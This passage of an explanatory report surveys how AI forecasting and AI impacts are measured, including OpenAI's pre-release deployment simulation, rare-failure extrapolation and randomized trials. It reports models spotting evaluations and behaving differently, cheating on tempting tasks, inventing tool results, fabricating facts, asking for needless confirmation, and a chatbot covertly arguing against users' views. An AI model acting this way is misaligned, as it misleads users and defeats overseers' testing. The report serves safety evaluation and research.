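Of the 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, so most AI forecasters would have improved by copying it. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, showed good evidence of beating it. That evidence disappears after a correction for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system for its high score, which came partly from the same questions, so luck could still have contributed. The superforecasters' score comes from only 57 resolved market questions.

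### FutureEval and the shrinking gap

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare AI and people on the same questions at nearly the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus chose the bots that had done best on a separate set of questions, so no bot could make the team through luck on the 99. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, which meets Good Judgment's objection about people working alone. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

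For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If a question resolves "no", the score uses the probabilities given to "no". A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. This rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. For example, if the bots give an event a 1% chance and the professionals give it 5%, the bots lose 161 points if it happens and gain about 4 if it doesn't.

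| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they assigned it 99.7% as much.

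*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 93.5% of such tournaments. This does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in each direction, so either team could be moderately better. The 20-point gap of 2025 is far outside that range, which is strong evidence that the bots caught up most of the way. The change between spring and summer is too small to distinguish from chance.

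Only the best bots, working as a team, reached parity with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08 against them. In a ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

### Why back-tests of language models mislead

Back-testing an AI forecaster on past events would be a quicker way to measure its accuracy, since the outcomes are already known. But information about the outcome can reach the forecaster, a problem called leakage. If a model was trained on text from 2026, that text may include the result of a 2025 election. A model with an earlier training cutoff may still find the result by searching the web. Filtering pages by date doesn't always prevent this, because websites update old pages.

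Leaked answers to a small share of questions can make a forecaster look much better than it is. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20 (lower is better), but the answers to a fifth of the questions have leaked to it and it scores 0.01 on those. Its overall score will be 0.162, and its skill compared with always forecasting 50% will rise from 0.20 to 0.35.

Researchers can limit leakage by using only events after the model's training cutoff and controlling what it can search. Good Judgment reports that the *Financial Times* did a back-test of this kind on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and that an AI system was about as accurate as the market. According to its written explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices, so matching the market's accuracy shows little independent skill. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters held their forecast of a September 2025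 rate cut at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' advantage on that question was less than 0.01 in Brier score.

### Simulated worlds

Live questions prevent leakage but take weeks or months to resolve. Rare events hardly ever occur in a small set of questions, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems by asking models about simulated worlds. They run a simulation to a certain point, write a report on its state and ask a model what will happen next. Then they replay the world from that point, usually 1,000 times, with different random events. If a flood happens in 120 of 1,000 replays, its probability is about 12%, and a model that forecast 30% has a squared error of (0.30 − 0.12)², or about 0.032. In the real world, the flood would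 either happen or not, and it would be hard to tell from that one outcome whether 30% was too high.

One study tested 24 AI models on a city simulator, a strategy game and a model of epidemics. More capable AI models generally did better, but simple rules were often hard to beat.

- **Rare events:** In the city simulator, disasters and other rare events had an average probability of 1.5%. Every model overestimated them, with average forecasts from 5% to 30%. Sixteen of the 24 still beat a rule that used the frequency of similar events in other cities.
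- **Conditional forecasts:** In the strategy game, models learned one true fact about the future and revised their forecasts. When the fact mattered, they usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, and on average they gained almost nothing. No model beat a rule that ignored the fact and used frequencies from other games.
- **Interventions:** Models forecast infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 that answered every question beat a rule that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

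The models had no forecasting scaffold and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so Cassi's system might do much better. The strategy game rule also had an advantage because it used data from other games that the models never saw. Still, a high score on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good conditional forecasts.

### Forecasts of experimental results

Many questions about AI's impact are about cause and effect, such as whether a tutoring program will raise test scores. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested AI models on such questions. Economists often publish a detailed plan for an experiment before they run it. Vivalt gave these plans to the models, without web access, and asked how large the effects would be. One question was how much a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something.

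To prevent leakage, Vivalt tested each model only on papers whose results all first appeared after its training cutoff. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The errors below are mean squared errors, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
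| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 39% lower than that of the stricter rule. Some of the remaining error comes from chance in the experiments. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this part, the model's error was 62% lower than that of predicting zero. Five of the six models tested also gave accurate uncertainty ranges. The ranges that should have contained 80% of results contained between 75% and 83%.

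Leakage probably doesn't explain these results. When Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, the model still beat the average of the remaining papers. A bigger limitation is the selection of questions. Vivalt kept 1,459 of 14,103 questions for the main analysis, mainly because most of the others had no clear match in the published results. Experiments with detailed plans may also be easier to forecast. Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same effects, so the study can't show whether AI is better at this than economists are.

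The experiments covered many kinds of economic policy, and a trial of an AI tool would fit the same format. But it is much easier to forecast how a coding assistant will affect programmers in a six-month trial than to forecast programming jobs in 2035, which also depend on how many firms adopt the assistant, what they pay for it and what better tools replace it.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

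Alexander lists several types of forecast on which AI's skill is still unproven. One is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

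Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead people about causes. Suppose half of all firms are growing and half are shrinking. Growing firms hire 60 people a year without coding agents and 45 with them, while shrinking firms hire 20 without and 15 with. If 80% of growing firms adopt agents but only 20% of shrinking firms do, adopters will hire 39 people on average and non-adopters will hire 28. A forecaster who predicts that adopters will hire more is right, even though agents reduce hiring by a quarter at every firm that uses them.

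One solution is to forecast many combinations of circumstances separately. In this example, the combinations are growing and shrinking firms, each with and without agents. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI. This works only if the forecaster includes the variables that matter. At least one company sells forecasts made in a similar way, but Alexander knows of no study of their accuracy.

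Alexander writes that the best AI forecasters, like the best human forecasters, have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. One such miss is weak evidence of a bias, but Lee and colleagues found that models underestimated growth in their strategy game, where most quantities rose strongly after the forecasts. At the longest range, results exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, rather than the expected 25% or less. The models made the same mistake with historical measles data.

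No AI forecaster has a record on questions that take years to resolve, because the current systems are too new. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, and most of ForecastBench's resolved questions are also short-range. Simulated worlds can test longer-range forecasts immediately, and in those tests the models' errors on numerical forecasts grew as they forecast further ahead. In the strategy game, errors were more than twice as large for forecasts 150 turns ahead as for forecasts 30 turns ahead.

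## Simulating a deployment before release

A developer can try to forecast how a new model will behave by replaying past conversations with real users, which are more realistic than a simulated world. OpenAI has tested this approach on its own releases. For behaviors too rare to appear in such a replay, developers can instead extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test.

### Why safety tests don't measure frequency

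Ordinary safety tests cover only the situations their writers thought of, and they often use deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Such prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on them can be a poor guide to the rate in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the share of unsafe replies to hard prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% in the test but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use.

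Models can also recognize tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, the model labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its pre-release testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

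Counting how often a model mentions being tested can understate how often it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports earlier AISI results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For the model before it, the figures were 72% and 11%.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in safety tests of long tasks than in comparable real situations, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognize a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results a lot, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it wasn't.

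A small experiment on a newer model fits this finding. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line mentions both the test and its purpose, so the result doesn't show which mattered. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

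A developer could correct for these effects if it knew their size. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has published almost nothing about their size. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It didn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

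### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
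4. **Freeze.** For each behavior, the developer fixes a grader (here, written instructions that an AI model follows to label replies). The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same graders label the new model's replies to real users.

If 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies in real use. The same grader labels the regenerated and real replies, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes equally often in both. The forecast could therefore match the measured rate exactly even if both were wrong.

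OpenAI tried the method on its GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 behaviors it tracked, 11 involve harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and 9 involve deception and similar faults, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

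The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are back-tests. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, more than a month after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, so OpenAI could not have used those exact numbers to decide whether to release the model.

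### Forecasts and actual rates

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common, at least when the change was large. OpenAI could compare it with the older test, Challenging Prompts, on nine behaviors across three releases, or 27 cases. The actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Among those 13, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where it recorded no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change.

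In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the older test 9 times. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it has less reason to trust a predicted direction than the 92% suggests.

Across all 20 behaviors and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates. Half of each method's forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate.

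OpenAI's formal test against this baseline also found no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the largest successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
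| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 actually fabricated them more often. The simulation also underestimated calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. Its forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about 3.

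The overall result depends largely on a few common behaviors, because the scoring rule gives more weight to errors on them. The simulation would have beaten the baseline on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by much more if invented tool results were excluded. OpenAI also made a copying error, registering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was. Correcting this raised the test's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

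The simulation therefore passes part of the test for a useful forecast. It adds information when behavior changes a lot, beating the baseline on 8 of 11 such behaviors. It beat the baseline on only 3 of the 9 behaviors that changed less, so its errors there mostly outweighed the information it added.

The audit step has a shorter record. OpenAI knows of one significant new kind of misbehavior in ChatGPT during the period, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated conversations found it, but only in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases on average. OpenAI assumed that its audit would catch any behavior that appeared at least ten times, but one known success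 isn't enough to show that.

### Old conversations and an unfaithful copy

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample was collected or because the simulated conditions differ from the real product. After releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI separated these two sources of error by having the model also regenerate replies in newer conversations from its own deployment.

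Suppose the new model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies when it regenerates replies in old conversations, 12 times when it does so in new ones, and 30 times in actual use. The forecast of 10 is then too low by a factor of 3. A factor of 1.2 comes from the change in conversations, because the first two rates come from the same simulation. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the difference between simulated and real conditions, because the last two rates come from the same set of conversations. The two errors can partly cancel if they go in opposite directions.

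The largest errors came mostly from flaws in the simulated conditions. Had the conditions been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from the real product's, a problem it has since fixed. This makes the failure on calculator hacking less worrying, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

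The other source of error, changes in the mix of conversations, will remain. For the typical behavior, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in users' behavior are not the only possible cause. Sampling only the most recent conversations would probably reduce the error, but the mix can still change after release.

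The simulation largely solved the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from tests of scheming and cheating. On this and two related measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

### Tools and outside auditors

Agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files, networks and earlier actions. The developer can't recreate all of this exactly. It also can't run an unreleased model on live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

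OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model imitate the tools. In an experiment with about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, it gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing.

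This is encouraging, but OpenAI included only sessions for which it had the full code. The judge was also GPT-5.4, the same model that imitated the tools, and a stronger model might detect differences that it missed. Realistic sessions also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of how often a behavior occurs, as the chatbot results show.

Companies usually can't share users' conversations with outside researchers because they are private. OpenAI therefore repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, slightly better than chance. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the results might be worse for another company's model.

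### Behaviors too rare to appear in a test

Even a very large simulation can miss a behavior that is almost certain to occur in use. If a model does something with probability r in each reply, independently of the others, the chance that it happens at least once in N replies is

1 − (1 − r)^N

Suppose a model causes a catastrophic failure once in 10 million replies, so that r is 0.0000001.

| Replies | Chance of at least one failure |
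|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 100 million | 99.995% |

A simulation of a million replies would probably miss the failure, which would almost certainly occur within 100 million real replies. If a developer finds no failures in a million simulated replies, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate r is below about 3 in a million. That still allows for up to 300 failures in 100 million replies.

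In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it almost always refuses may still have a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by sampling many replies, or calculate it for one specific reply from the probabilities the model gives each word.

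They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the probability for the riskiest of n prompts. They found that it approximately follows

−ln Q(n) = C / n^k

C and k are constants fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. Multiplying n by ten then shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The formula implies that each further factor of ten shrinks it by a third of its current value.

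| Number of prompts (n) | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 |

In this example, the developer would almost certainly see no failures in the test, but could forecast that someone who tries 100,000 such prompts will find one that works in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

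Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts would produce such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, though mostly where the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for Jones and colleagues' method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

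Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. A model can phrase the same instructions in many ways, so the real risk is higher. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted that the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

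Many prompts that are each unlikely to elicit a failure can also add up to a serious risk. If each of n prompts has an elicitation probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. With 100,000 prompts, each with p = 0.00001, that chance is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, so a developer who forecast a 1% chance of a failure could easily face a 20% chance.

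*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of each prompt more efficiently, then applies the same branch of statistics to untested prompts. This could reduce the compute the method needs for whole replies, where the main obstacle is the compute used by repeated sampling.

The experiments covered deployments at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Companies' models answer billions of prompts a day, so extrapolating to real use would still go far beyond that range. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the curve by six factors of ten, and the effect of a small error in k grows with each one. The fit also depends on only ten prompts, so a different random sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

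### New uses, adapting users and changing tools

Both methods rely on future prompts resembling the sampled ones, so neither accounts for distribution shift. For example, if a developer connects a chatbot to users' email for the first time, past conversations contain no examples of how the model handles an inbox.

Users also react to the model. Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply, so it can't show what happens when a user rephrases a request that the new model refused, or trusts a more capable model with a harder task. OpenAI tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement, but those were preliminary experiments with chatbots. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who choose their prompts in advance, whereas real attackers adjust their prompts based on what has worked. An attacker who finds a successful prompt can also post it online. Failures would then no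 longer be independent, and r could rise suddenly for a whole group of users.

An agent's reply that looks harmless may be one step in a harmful sequence, and the state of the agent's tools changes along the way. OpenAI paused its internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and used the failures to write new tests. OpenAI found that improving the model on these tests also made it safer in real use. It recommends that tests match the mix and length of the tasks a model will do after release. A developer can only guess at these for a model that works for much longer than any before it.

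## Randomized trials of AI in use

Simulating a deployment can show how often a model is likely to misbehave, but not whether its users will work faster or learn more. Researchers can measure those effects with a randomized trial, in which they randomly choose which people, classes or tasks get an AI system and compare their results with those of the rest. Apart from the AI, the two groups should differ only in small, random ways, and researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who didn't can mislead, because keen users may have been faster to begin with.

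Researchers can also use a trial's result to score earlier forecasts, as Vivalt did with AI models' forecasts of economic experiments. But the result covers only one group of people using one system for one period.

### Experienced programmers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

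Developers defined the tasks before random assignment, so AI could not make them look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. Both can inflate the results of trials that count lines of code or pull requests.

Before the results were known, 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and were paid for accurate forecasts of its result. In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

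| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 43 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 39 |
| Baseline rule: no effect | 0% | 19 |

The baseline rule beat every group, and would still have done so if the true slowdown had been only 2%. But the experts all answered the same question, so their misses are closer to one shared error than to 88 independent ones.

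The developers knew their own work well enough that their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how much AI would help, even after many hours of using it. A company that asks its programmers whether AI saves time could therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

Earlier trials had given the experts reason for optimism. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues report that GitHub Copilot made them 56% faster. But the task required no knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs.

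Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions) and lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to test them separately. If they are right, the same AI tools could still have helped a programmer starting a new project.

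### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

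METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to join a trial that required them to do half their work without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do slow work by hand.

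If a trial leaves out even a few tasks, researchers can miss most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and the other two each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a reduction of 5%.

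The 66% may overstate AI's value, though. Without AI, the developer might never have attempted the two long tasks, in which case AI added two finished tasks rather than saving 36 hours. Some of METR's participants said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models probably speed developers up meaningfully. That is plausible, since the people and tasks missing from the trial were mostly those that AI helps most, but the trial can't show how large the speedup is.

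Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they rely on the kind of judgment that failed in the first trial. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff, who probably had the earlier trial in mind, gave lower estimates than any other subgroup. Another survey in 2027 could show whether people then report a factor of 2.5, but it couldn't show whether their reports are accurate.

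METR is considering other designs. Researchers could assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But even more developers might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Researchers could also give everyone the same tasks, but those tasks would be less like the developers' own work.

### Four trials of AI tutors

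Trials of AI tutors in 2026 found both positive and negative effects. Education researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD) to compare results across different tests. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| Setting | Students | Use of AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, junior secondary schools | 1,763 | Teacher-led lessons with Gemini | +0.26 SD in mathematics |
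| Tennessee, middle schools | Below grade level, in 18 schools | Khan Academy with an optional AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year in mathematics |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 | Tutor built into courses | −0.37 SD in final grades |
| 19 universities | 7,200 | Tools designed by each instructor | +0.26 to +0.32 SD in exams |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers used Google's AI in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teachers introduced each topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a discussion. The control classes continued their usual lessons. The confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, because the trial randomized 48 classes rather than 1,763 individual students. The trial measured the effect of the whole package, including the devices and the new lesson structure, so it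 can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

Students used the tool more than Google had expected. Of these students, 69% reached the planned 12 hours, while in other research Google cites, voluntary use of new tools often stays around 5%.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in Tennessee of the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students could reach the tutor with one click but made little use of it. Although 96% tried it, a typical student wrote to it on only about one practice day in three. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

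The gains were similar to those other studies had found for Khan Academy without AI. Those studies were separate from the trial, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tutor added nothing. But someone who forecast a large gain because the tutor could explain mathematics would have been wrong mainly because they overestimated how often students would ask it for help.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found that access to an AI tutor at the University of Maryland lowered grades by 0.37 SD in comparisons among sections of the same course. Students' activity on the university's learning website fell by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by an estimated 0.29 SD, but this estimate is less certain.

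*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only 15% of students in the study used the tutor, so it is hard to see how using it could have caused such a large fall in grades. If 15% of the students with access used the tutor and the others were unaffected, users' grades would have to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37/0.15). If only half the students had access and all the users were among them, the figure would be about 1.2 SD. Either effect would be very large. The tutor may have changed how instructors taught or how non-users studied, or the sections may have differed by chance, since only 30 instructors took part. The university has held off on a wider release.

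In the fourth trial, university instructors designed their own AI tools, such as practice exams, coaches that ask questions, and simulated clients. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised exams that students took without AI (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). They attribute the difference from the Maryland result to instructors' knowledge of their own classes.

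This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the trial didn't test it, because no group received a centrally designed tool. The trial also differed from the Maryland trial in its subjects, its measure of learning, and the technical help that researchers gave instructors. Li and colleagues excluded the results of ten courses because students could have used AI in the exams. The reason is sensible, but they had not preregistered the exclusion.

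### Persuasion in arranged and ordinary conversations

Persuasion is the clearest example of how much an effect can shrink outside an arranged experiment. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations. AI was more persuasive, even when the human persuaders chose their subjects and researched them in advance. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

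All of these people had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when an opportunity arose. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

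| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Change in support, percentage points | 95% confidence interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | 1 | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter an argument about basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but 40% of the group never encountered one.

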